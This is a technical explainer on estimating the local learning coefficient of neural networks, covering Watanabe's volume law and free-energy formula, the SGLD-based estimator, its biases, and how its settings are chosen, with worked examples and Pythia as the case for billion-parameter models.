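# Estimating the local learning coefficient of billion-parameter language models

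## What the local learning coefficient measures and why it is tracked during training

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly a neural network's loss constrains its parameters near a particular setting. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. Watanabe's original coefficient describes a whole model and its data. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined a local version for a single trained network and showed how to estimate it by sampling nearby settings. Researchers now estimate the LLC at many points during training because, in small networks, its jumps have coincided with the formation of new internal structure.

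### The loss as a function of the parameters

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next in a text. Its parameters, a billion or more in a large model, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Training adjusts them to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, for the right token.

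For a fixed body of text, the loss depends only on the model's parameters. If the model has $d$ parameters, the loss defines a landscape over a $d$-dimensional space, and a training run is a mostly downhill path through it. A checkpoint, written $w^*$, is a saved copy of the parameters at one point on that path.

Many points in this landscape represent the same function. For example, a neuron with the common ReLU activation passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. This freedom exists everywhere in parameter space, but other freedoms appear only at special settings. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Its incoming weights can then take any values, because its output has no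 effect on the rest of the network. The LLC is worth measuring more than once because this second kind of freedom depends on where training has taken the parameters.

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to small parameter changes, is positive definite everywhere. Neural networks fail both conditions, so they are singular, and the textbook formulas that measure complexity by counting parameters do not apply to them.

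The loss alone does not show what kind of solution a network has learned. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) give the standard reason in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. One network may reach a given loss by memorizing its training data, which uses a large fraction of its weights, while another may reach the same loss with a general solution that needs few of them. The two could behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs.

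### The volume law

The LLC measures slack by volume. Take a small ball around $w^*$, where $w^*$ is a local minimum of the loss, and collect every setting in the ball whose loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Call the volume of this set $V(\varepsilon)$. As the tolerance goes to zero the volume shrinks too, and Watanabe's theory gives the form of the shrinkage:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1} \qquad (\varepsilon \to 0).$$

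The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The constant $c$ is positive, and the multiplicity $m$ is a positive integer that equals 1 in the simplest cases, where the logarithm disappears. A small $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks slowly and many nearby settings are almost as good as $w^*$. Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ in terms of information: when $m=1$, halving an already small tolerance divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$, so singling out the acceptable settings takes $\lambda$ more bits.

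*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) explains the coefficient with three small cases that show what the exponent measures. Here $K$ denotes the excess loss over the minimum.

Suppose the data constrain all $d$ parameters, with $K = w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$. The parameter settings with $K<\varepsilon$ form a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. Making $K$ steeper in some directions turns the ball into an ellipsoid, which changes the constant $c$ but not the exponent.

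With two parameters and $K(u,v) = (u+v)^2$, only the sum matters, so raising $u$ while lowering $v$ by the same amount does not change $K$. The settings with $K<\varepsilon$ form a strip along the line $u+v=0$. The strip's length does not depend on $\varepsilon$ and its width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which gives $\lambda = 1/2$. This one half comes from the only constrained direction in the two-parameter space.

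In the last case, the loss rises along a direction only as the fourth power, $K = u^4$. The acceptable interval is $|u| < \varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the direction contributes $1/4$. It is less constrained than a quadratic direction and more constrained than a free one, which contributes zero.

Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the volume by a factor of 10,000 for two fully constrained parameters, 100 for the strip, and 10 for the quartic direction.

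If the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their contributions to $\lambda$ add, so $u^2+v^4$ has $\lambda = 3/4$. Levine works out the product $K = a^2b^2$ on a square, where the minimum is a cross made of the two axes. The acceptable region lies close to that cross and has area of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. The matrix of second derivatives is zero at the centre of the cross, so counting constrained directions from the curvature there would give zero, and $\lambda$ is not in general half that count.

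Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near $w^*$ leaves the exponent $\lambda$ unchanged, which is not true of the volume at a fixed tolerance or of most measures based on curvature. But $\lambda$ is a limit as $\varepsilon \to 0$, whereas every measurement uses a finite tolerance. Furman and Lau (2024) note in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that nobody had calculated the exact coefficient for any deep nonlinear network. For language models there are only estimates, written $\hat\lambda$, which are made by sampling parameters near the checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises.

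The LLC measures how precisely a given architecture must set its parameters to implement a solution, not how complicated the solution is in itself. The word "complexity", which much of this literature uses for $\lambda$, can therefore mislead. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived model that has a single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The lookup table is at $w=0$, where the squared error rises as the sixteenth power of $w$, and has $\lambda = 1/16$. The identity function has $\lambda = 1/2$, so the lookup table is the simpler of the two by this measure in this model. Real networks are not built like this, and Lau and colleagues suspect that the LLCs of real networks also reflect the algorithm, but they leave this to future research.

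### How a complex solution displaces a simple one

This exponent is of more interest than other descriptions of a valley's bottom because of a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over all parameter settings and, after seeing $n$ examples, reweights each setting by how well it predicted them. The result is the posterior, which is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on the examples. The free energy $F_n$ of a region around $w^*$ is the negative logarithm of the total weight in that region. A region with lower free energy contains a larger share of the posterior.

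Watanabe's free-energy formula describes how this quantity grows with the amount of data:

$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

The full statement also has a term $-(m-1)\log\log n$ and a remainder that stays bounded in probability. The $\lambda \log n$ term follows, roughly, from the volume law. With $n$ examples, a learner can hardly distinguish settings whose excess loss is below about $1/n$. These settings fill a volume of order $n^{-\lambda}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda \log n$. For a regular model, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, and this term becomes the familiar penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ per parameter. The coefficient also governs generalization. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is $\lambda/n$ to leading order.

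The formula sets up a competition between fit and slack. Let solution A have the higher loss and the lower coefficient, and let B have the lower loss and the higher coefficient. Ignoring the smaller terms, B has the lower free energy once

$$n\,(L_A - L_B) > (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n.$$

The left side grows in proportion to $n$ and the right side only as $\log n$, so the posterior favors A when there is little data and B once there is enough. Near the value of $n$ where the two sides are equal, the posterior moves from one region of parameter space to another. This shift is called a phase transition in singular learning theory.

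*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) checks this in a network small enough to solve by hand. The network compresses six input features, only one of them active at a time, into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. Its 18 parameters are six two-dimensional vectors, one per feature, and six biases. In one solution the vectors form a regular hexagon. Rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, which leaves 17 constrained directions and $\lambda = 17/2 = 8.5$. In another solution, five vectors form a pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth feature. That feature's vector and bias are then free to vary, which leaves 14 constrained directions and $\lambda = 14/2 = 7$. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874, compared with 0.04819 for the hexagon.

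Chen and colleagues calculated from the free-energy formula that the hexagon should take over near $n = 600$. They then sampled the posterior directly, with ten datasets at each sample size, and found the switch between 600 and 700. The agreement is good, but the two losses and two coefficients alone put the crossing near 445, so the terms that the short formula drops still matter at this size. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula holds as $n$ goes to infinity and that they apply it at a few hundred examples.

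### A theorem about Bayesian learning, a hypothesis about training

Developers train large language models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a related method rather than Bayesian updating. These methods follow a single path and take each step on a small batch of data. The free-energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning, and it is a hypothesis that the same trade-off between loss and $\lambda$ shapes gradient training. Levine lists this connection among the field's open problems.

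When Chen and colleagues trained the toy model with SGD from a poor starting point, the loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. The plateaus lay at solutions from the same polygon family, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop in loss. They proposed that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior as data accumulate, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. But not every posterior transition occurs in training. They never saw SGD move from pentagon to hexagon, a transition that the formula predicts well. A posterior can shift its weight between distant regions as $n$ grows, but an optimizer has to travel between them, and a barrier may lie in the way.

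Some theoretical work narrows the gap between SGD and Bayesian theory. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late phase of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They argue that, for reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a softened version of the Bayesian posterior, corrected for which regions the optimizer can reach. The pentagon seems to require this correction. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with added noise at small learning rates and finds a pull toward the more singular parts of the set where the loss is zero. However, a language model's loss on ordinary text never reaches zero, and networks with non-analytic activations such as ReLU would need a separate theory.

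A more basic problem is that the volume law assumes $w^*$ is a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't, since the loss is still falling. If some direction leads downhill from $w^*$, the set of settings with loss below $L(w^*)+\varepsilon$ keeps a positive volume however small $\varepsilon$ becomes, so there is no exponent to measure. Levine treats choosing the right quantity at such points as part of the open problem. The sampling method still returns a number there, but it is less clear than the definition suggests what that number estimates. Even at a true minimum, the theory needs regularity conditions, and Lau and colleagues say they do not know how reasonable the main one is for real data.

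The case for using $\hat\lambda$ on networks trained by gradient descent is largely empirical. In one supporting experiment, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most runs reached a training loss of essentially zero, but their $\hat\lambda$ values differed, and the runs with lower estimates had higher test accuracy. Because the true coefficients are unknown, only the ordering of the estimates is informative.

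### One number per checkpoint

The LLC is attractive for large models because estimating it requires little prior knowledge of how the network works. Researchers usually find out how a network does something through mechanistic interpretability, in which they guess which components carry out a computation and test the guess by intervening on them. Ji and colleagues observe that such accounts are assembled by hand, one task and one checkpoint at a time. Estimating $\lambda$ requires only the parameters, the loss and some data. The hope is that a curve of estimates from every checkpoint will climb when the network builds new structure and stay flat in between, even if nobody thought to look for that structure. Researchers have already used such curves to divide training into stages in small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The curve can show when something changed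 but not which computation changed, though even that would be very useful for monitoring a long training run. Levine describes the evidence for these jumps as coming from relatively small networks so far and the validation as preliminary.

Testing whether the hope holds at a billion parameters requires checkpoints from throughout a large training run, and most developers publish only the final one. The main exception in this literature is Pythia, a public family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each released with 154 checkpoints. The training data, a large text collection called the Pile, are also public, so researchers can evaluate any checkpoint's loss on the kind of text it was trained on. Urdshals and colleagues have estimated the LLC across training for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

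## The estimator and its sampler, step by step

In principle, $\lambda$ could be estimated directly from the free-energy formula by computing the free energy $F_n$ of the region around the checkpoint, subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ and dividing by $\log n$. Lau and colleagues call this the idealized estimator because $F_n$ is the logarithm of an integral over all parameters at once, which nobody can compute for a large network. Their practical estimator instead uses an average loss over sampled parameter settings. It relies on a result that Watanabe originally proved for comparing statistical models.

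### From the tempered posterior to the estimator

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, worked with a tempered posterior, in which a number $\beta$, the inverse temperature, scales the influence of the data:

$$p_\beta(w) \propto e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w).$$

At $\beta=1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and at $\beta=0$ only the prior remains. Let $F_n(\beta)$ be the negative logarithm of the integral of the right-hand side. Its derivative with respect to $\beta$ is the average of $nL_n(w)$ over the tempered posterior, written $\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n]$. Since $F_n(0)=0$, the free energy is

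$$F_n = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(w)]\,d\beta.$$

The integrand falls steadily as $\beta$ grows, so it equals its mean over the interval at exactly one value, $\beta^*$. A single average at $\beta^*$ therefore gives the free energy. Finding $\beta^*$ exactly is hard, as *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) points out, but Watanabe proved that $\beta^*\log n$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

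The coefficient $\lambda$ enters this average through the volume law. Take the simplest case, $m=1$, where the settings with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ fill a volume $c\,\varepsilon^\lambda$. The volume per unit of excess loss $K$ is then proportional to $K^{\lambda-1}$. Tempering multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta K}$, so the excess loss of a random draw has a density proportional to

$$K^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta K}.$$

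This is a gamma distribution, and its mean is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying the mean excess loss by $n\beta$ therefore recovers $\lambda$, which gives the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

For a million examples and $\beta=1/\log n$, the multiplier $n\beta$ is about 72,400. If the sampled settings have a mean loss 0.01 nats above the checkpoint's, the estimate is about 724.

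Watanabe's proof evaluates the same gamma integral for arbitrary singularities and accounts for the noise from having only $n$ examples. When the model can represent the truth, that noise adds a random error of at most about $\sqrt{\lambda\beta/2}$ to the estimate. With $\lambda=100$ and a million examples, this bound is about 1.9, so the theoretical sampling error is small compared with the practical problems described below. The average also has an advantage over the free energy itself, which contains the term $-(m-1)\log\log n$. At a million examples, that term would lower the idealized estimate by 0.19 for each unit of $m-1$. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) gives expansions showing that the expected average has no such term.

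### Why the inverse temperature is 1/log n

The product $n\beta$ must be large, because the volume law holds only for small excess losses and a typical draw has an excess loss of $\lambda/(n\beta)$. But $\beta$ itself must be small, because the loss on $n$ examples differs randomly from the expected loss, and in the exponent of the tempered posterior these differences are of order $\sqrt\beta$. At $\beta=1$ they are as large as the effect under study.

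Watanabe's theorem covers $\beta=\beta_0/\log n$ for any positive constant $\beta_0$, since $\beta$ then goes to zero while $n\beta$ goes to infinity. Setting $\beta_0=1$ is special because the average loss then also matches the free energy to leading order. For estimating $\lambda$ alone, the theory determines how $\beta$ should scale with $n$ but not the value of $\beta_0$, and researchers working with large models do adjust it.

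### Keeping the samples near the checkpoint

A posterior over the whole parameter space would be the wrong distribution for a local quantity. A long enough chain would leave for other regions of low loss, and the average would describe those. In directions that the loss does not constrain at all, nothing would stop the samples from moving indefinitely far. The definition of the LLC avoids both problems with a small ball around $w^*$, but a hard boundary is awkward for a sampler that follows gradients. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian term of strength $\gamma$:

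$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

In an unconstrained direction, this leaves the samples with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\gamma$ around the checkpoint.

Existing theory does not fully justify the substitution. Lau and colleagues state that the localized average and the localized free energy share the same leading terms, with some coefficient $\tilde\lambda$. They conjecture that $\tilde\lambda$ equals the LLC, but the conditions on $\gamma$ under which this would hold are unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) add in *From Global to Local* that Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded set of parameters, whereas a Gaussian has unbounded support.

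### The SGLD update

Sampling from this distribution starts from Langevin diffusion, a continuous random motion that drifts toward higher probability while noise pushes it in all directions. Under mild conditions, it spends time in each region in proportion to the region's probability. A computer has to take finite steps, and for a large network it also has to estimate each gradient from a small batch of data. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, does both. One step changes the parameters by

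$$\Delta w_t = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma\,(w^*-w_t)\Big] + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0,\epsilon I).$$

The first term in the brackets, the gradient of the loss on a minibatch of $m$ examples, moves the parameters toward lower loss, as in ordinary training. The second term pulls them back toward the checkpoint in proportion to their distance from it. The last term, $\eta_t$, adds independent Gaussian noise of variance $\epsilon$ to every parameter. When the sampler starts at a minimum, the noise raises the loss until the gradient balances the noise, and the estimator measures how far the loss has risen.

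The step size $\epsilon$ (not the loss tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the volume law) appears in both the drift and the noise, and this link sets the temperature. Reducing the noise without changing the drift would make the sampler draw from a colder distribution and lower the average loss.

A single $\epsilon$ has to serve every parameter, although the loss may be thousands of times steeper in some than in others. Preconditioned SGLD gives each parameter $i$ its own step size. It keeps a running average $v_{t,i}$ of the squared minibatch gradient $g_{t,i}$, as the RMSProp optimizer does:

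$$v_{t,i} = \alpha v_{t-1,i} + (1-\alpha)g_{t,i}^2, \qquad \epsilon_{t,i} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}+a},$$

$$\Delta w_{t,i} = \frac{\epsilon_{t,i}}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,g_{t,i} + \gamma\,(w^*_i-w_{t,i})\Big] + N(0,\epsilon_{t,i}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is slightly below 1 and $a$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with large gradients take small steps and receive little noise. Constant step sizes for each parameter would leave the chain's target distribution unchanged, but these step sizes change as the chain moves, so an exact method would need a correction term, which practical versions usually omit. The rescaling treats each parameter separately, so it cannot adapt to a steep direction that combines many parameters. Even so, Hitchcock and Hoogland found preconditioned SGLD the most effective of five samplers in networks whose true coefficients are known.

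### The whole procedure

1. Load the checkpoint $w^*$. Choose the data, the inverse temperature $n\beta$, the localization strength $\gamma$, the step size $\epsilon$, the minibatch size, the number of steps $T$ and the number of early steps $B$ to discard.
2. Compute the baseline loss $L_n(w^*)$.
3. Start a chain at $w=w^*$.
4. Draw a minibatch, compute the loss and its gradient at the current parameters, and store the loss.
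5. Apply the SGLD update, plain or preconditioned.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the chain has taken $T$ steps.
7. Discard the first $B$ losses, average the rest, subtract the baseline and multiply by $n\beta$.
8. Run further chains from step 3 with new noise and new minibatches, and average their estimates.

The stored losses come from the same forward pass as the gradients, so a sampling step takes about as much compute as a step of SGD training. The early steps of each chain are discarded as burn-in because the chain starts at the bottom of the valley, where the losses are too low to represent the distribution. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of every chain in their experiments on deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices without nonlinearities.

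Lau and colleagues compute the baseline on the full dataset, while Hitchcock and Hoogland use the loss on the first minibatch. Using one minibatch takes less computation but introduces an error that every draw in the chain shares, so a longer chain does not average it away. With $n\beta$ at 72,400, a baseline error of 0.001 nats moves the estimate by about 72. Hitchcock and Hoogland also ran only one chain per network so that they could use the computation for more networks.

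*DevInterp* (2024), a Python library by van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues at the research organisation Timaeus, implements most of this procedure. The user passes a PyTorch model and a data loader to the `sample` function, together with an `LLCEstimator` object that collects the losses and computes the estimate. The library supplies the `SGLD` update as an optimizer, and the `default_nbeta` helper derives $n\beta$ from the data loader. After sampling, the estimate is in the results under `llc/mean`. The call takes a few lines of code, but according to the library's notes, LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science" and reliable results take time.

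### What the estimator returns for a quadratic loss

When the loss is exactly quadratic, the estimate has a closed form. Choose coordinates $u_i$ around the checkpoint so that the excess loss is $\frac12\sum_i\mu_i u_i^2$, where $\mu_i\ge 0$ is the curvature in direction $i$. The localized posterior is then a product of independent Gaussians:

$$p(u) \propto \prod_i \exp\left(-\tfrac12(n\beta\mu_i+\gamma)\,u_i^2\right).$$

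The mean of $u_i^2$ is $1/(n\beta\mu_i+\gamma)$, so direction $i$ raises the mean loss by $\frac12\mu_i/(n\beta\mu_i+\gamma)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ and adding up the directions gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

Each direction contributes between zero and one half to the estimate. The contribution is nearly one half when $n\beta\mu_i$ is much larger than $\gamma$, because the data then constrain the direction much more strongly than the localization does. It is one quarter when the two are equal, and almost zero when $n\beta\mu_i$ is much smaller than $\gamma$. The estimate is therefore half of a soft count of the directions constrained by the data, with the threshold at a curvature of $\gamma/(n\beta)$.

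With $n\beta=1000$ and $\gamma=1$, three directions with curvatures of 1, 0.001 and 0.000001 contribute about 0.4995, 0.25 and 0.0005 to the estimate, for a total of 0.75. The true coefficient is 1.5, because all three directions have some curvature and the definition lets the tolerance go to zero. The estimate approaches 1.5 only as $n\beta$ grows with $\gamma$ fixed. When $n\beta\mu_i$ is far below $\gamma$ in every direction, the formula reduces to $\frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\sum_i\mu_i$, which measures total curvature instead of counting directions.

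Ji and colleagues give the same formula. They identify the sum without the factor $\frac12$ as the effective number of well-determined parameters, which David MacKay used in his 1992 work on Bayesian learning. MacKay's number counts the parameters that are determined by the data rather than by the prior. Here the localization term replaces the prior, so twice the estimate is MacKay's number for a prior centred on the checkpoint.

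For a quadratic loss, then, the estimator gives no information beyond the curvatures. For other losses, the estimate can differ from what the curvature formula gives. When $K=u^4$, the curvature at the minimum is zero, so the formula would give zero, but the gamma argument gives $1/4$ if the localization is weak enough not to interfere. How much such terms contribute to the estimate for a real language model is an empirical question.

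### Where the theory stops covering practice

The derivation assumes perfect samples from the localized posterior around a minimum. In practice, SGLD departs from this assumption in several ways, and the quadratic case shows how large the errors can be. The example here uses the settings that Lau and colleagues chose for deep linear networks of about 10 million and 100 million parameters: $\epsilon=2\times10^{-8}$, 50,000 steps, a million examples, minibatches of 500, and $\gamma=1$. The multiplier $n\beta$ is again about 72,400.

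**Fixed step size.** In the original theory, the step size shrinks toward zero during the run, while LLC estimation keeps it fixed. For a quadratic direction, write $k=n\beta\mu+\gamma$. With exact gradients, the discrete chain settles at a mean square displacement of

$$\frac{1}{k\,(1-\epsilon k/4)}$$

instead of $1/k$. This inflates the direction's contribution, and the chain diverges once $\epsilon k$ reaches 4. At the example settings, the inflation is 10% for a curvature of about 250, and divergence begins near 2,760. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise concludes that the SGLD estimator is probably biased even in the limit, by an amount that depends on the step size.

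**Short chains.** Shallow directions have the opposite problem. After $t$ steps from the checkpoint, the mean square displacement along a direction has reached only a fraction $1-e^{-\epsilon k t}$ of its final value. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 should contribute almost exactly one half to the estimate, but near the end of 50,000 steps it contributes about one quarter. In a completely flat direction, the noise moves the parameters by only about 0.03 over the whole run, although $\gamma=1$ would allow a standard deviation of 1. In such directions, the chain length rather than the localization strength determines how far the samples spread. A smaller step size reduces the bias in steep directions but slows movement along shallow ones even more. Preconditioning is meant to ease this conflict.

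**Minibatch gradients.** The random choice of examples adds noise to the gradient that the temperature does not account for. The variance this noise adds to each step is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, while the variance of the deliberate noise is proportional to $\epsilon$, so the minibatch noise would become negligible if the step size went to zero. At a fixed step size, some of it remains and acts like a higher temperature. Lau and colleagues found minibatch sampling as accurate as sampling with full gradients on a small ReLU network. This may not hold for language models, because the ratio of minibatch to deliberate noise variance also grows as $(n\beta)^2$ and with the variability of the gradients between examples, both of which can be very different in a language model.

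Some theorems bound such errors, but Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the assumptions of these theorems fail for the landscapes of interest. The usual results require the gradient to grow at most in proportion to the distance from some point. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that. An earlier theorem proves that the full-gradient version of the sampler diverges in this situation. For example, it diverges on $K=u^4$ because, far enough out, a gradient step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started, and the next step overshoots by more. At the example settings this begins at $|u|\approx 26$, which a short chain starting at zero would hardly ever reach.

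The theorems thus concern a chain's long-run behavior over the whole parameter space, whereas LLC estimation needs a chain to behave well for a limited time near one point. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of chains at this task as unexplained, and consider the region a chain effectively covers central to any explanation. The situation was much the same in August 2026. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), which computes coefficients algebraically for two-parameter models, still described SGLD estimation as lacking convergence guarantees and potentially resource-intensive to calibrate.

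**Checkpoints that are not minima.** This is probably the most serious gap for curves over training. Suppose that the loss could still fall by $\Delta$ from the checkpoint to the bottom of a nearby quadratic valley. If the localization is weak and the chain has time to get there, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat\lambda \approx \tfrac12\,(\text{number of constrained directions}) - n\beta\,\Delta.$$

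With $n\beta$ at 72,400, a 0.01-nat drop in the loss during sampling lowers the estimate by 724. The SGLD drift is a gradient step on the loss, so the chain tends to find such drops where they are available, and the estimate can be negative. Lau and colleagues report negative estimates and suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull to the checkpoint. These measures keep the chain from descending, but they also limit how much of the valley it explores. An estimate from the middle of training therefore reflects both the shape of the valley and how much further the loss can fall within it, in proportions that depend on the settings.

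There are two partial ways around the problem. Watanabe also proved a formula that compares average losses at two inverse temperatures:

$$\lambda \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\beta_1}[nL_n]-\mathbb{E}_{\beta_2}[nL_n]}{1/\beta_1-1/\beta_2}.$$

This version does not use the checkpoint's own loss, so an unfinished descent would not be subtracted from the result. But it requires a second set of chains, and the theorem still assumes that both sets sample properly around a minimum. Ji and colleagues instead replace the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the checkpoint's predictions to those of the altered model. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of the new loss. The estimate then describes how tightly the parameters are tied to the model's current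 predictions, whether or not those predictions are good.

The estimate can also be wrong when $w^*$ is a true minimum. The theory requires $w^*$ to have the lowest coefficient of all equally good settings in its neighborhood. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, the pull toward more singular minima becomes arbitrarily strong close to them, so a chain that starts at a less singular point could move to a more singular neighbor, and the estimate would then reflect the neighbor's coefficient.

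### Restricting the estimate to some weights or some data

The same procedure can measure one part of a network or its behavior on one kind of text. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, call the results refined LLCs. For a weight-refined LLC, they fix all weights except those of a chosen component, such as an attention head (a unit that passes information between positions in the text), and apply the volume law to that component's weights. The sampler then keeps only the part of each SGLD step that changes those weights. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different body of text, such as computer code, for both the gradients and the average. The two refinements can be combined. Refined LLCs of separate components do not generally add up to the LLC of the network. In the example $K=(u+v)^2$,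 each parameter has a coefficient of $1/2$ when the other is fixed at zero, but the pair also has a coefficient of $1/2$, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

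## Choosing the sampler's settings

Estimating the LLC, whether for a whole network or a single attention head, requires choosing an inverse temperature, a localization strength, a step size, the number and length of the chains, a burn-in, a minibatch size and a body of text. The estimate depends on all of these settings, and for a large network, theory fixes almost none of them. The inverse temperature and localization strength determine what the estimate measures, so they would affect it even with a perfect sampler. The other settings mostly determine how well the chain samples the chosen distribution. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) makes a similar distinction, calling the localization radius a "scale index" and the total chain length a "consistency control".

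Researchers judge the settings mainly from the loss trace, a plot of the minibatch loss at every step of a chain. In a healthy trace, the loss starts near the checkpoint's value, climbs, and then fluctuates around a steady level. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the difference between that level and the baseline.

### Inverse temperature

Watanabe's choice of $\beta=1/\log n$ gives $n\beta=n/\log n$, which is very large for modern training sets. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on 153.6 million sequences each. The rule would give an $n\beta$ of about 8.1 million for these models, but the researchers used 30.

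The calibration guide in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) explains why such a departure is convenient. Since $n\beta$ multiplies the gradient in the SGLD update, a larger value requires a smaller step size to keep the update stable. The gradient term then begins to dominate the noise that SGLD adds deliberately, and the sampler needs larger minibatches to reduce the gradient's own noise and longer chains to explore the valley. The guide therefore uses $n\beta=m/\log m$, where $m$ is the minibatch size, which gives 148 for $m=1{,}024$ and 9.2 for $m=32$. Watanabe's theorem allows $\beta$ to be any fixed multiple of $1/\log n$, but the theorem describes the limit as $n$ goes to infinity and is not guaranteed to hold at $n\beta=30$.

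If $n\beta$ is too low, the chain climbs far above the part of the valley where the volume law holds, and the trace levels off at a very high loss. At $n\beta=30$, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights average 3.3 nats more loss than the checkpoint, a very large rise for a language model.

If $n\beta$ is too high for the step size, the trace spikes or diverges. A smaller step prevents this, but the trace may then still be rising when the chain ends. A high $n\beta$ also magnifies errors in the baseline. An error of 0.01 nats moves the estimate by 0.3 at $n\beta=30$ and by 81,000 at $n\beta=8.1$ million. If the chain reaches a lower loss than the checkpoint's, the trace falls below the baseline.

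### Localization strength

If $\gamma$ is too low, little holds the chain near the checkpoint. The loss trace may creep upward without settling, or drop when the chain reaches a region of lower loss, and the samples may leave the neighborhood altogether. If $\gamma$ is too high, the chain cannot move far enough along shallow directions to change the loss noticeably. The trace then rises quickly and levels off at a low value. This looks like a healthy trace, so you can't tell from the plot that the localization is too strong.

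The soft count from the quadratic case shows how much this matters. Take four directions with curvatures of 1000, 10, 0.1 and 0. Three of them are constrained, so the true coefficient is 1.5. With $n\beta=30$, the contributions at two values of $\gamma$ are:

| Curvature | Contribution at γ = 300 | Contribution at γ = 3 | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
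| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

These figures assume a converged, unpreconditioned sampler, so the difference between 0.75 and 1.25 comes entirely from the choice of $\gamma$. The formula depends on $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ only through their ratio, so raising $n\beta$ from 30 to 3,000 at $\gamma=300$ would also give 1.25.

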